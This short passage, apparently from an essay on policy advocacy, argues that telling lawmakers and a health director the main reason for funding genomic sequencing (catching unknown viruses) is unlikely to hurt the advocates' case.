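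Judging by ControlAI's signatures and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, telling lawmakers the main reason may hurt advocates' case less than they fear. With the health director, one more sentence might be enough: "We also want this because it could catch a virus that nobody is looking for, and most of the extra money pays for that." He may still refuse to pay for the sequencing, but a director who would refuse after hearing this would have dropped it at the first budget cut.
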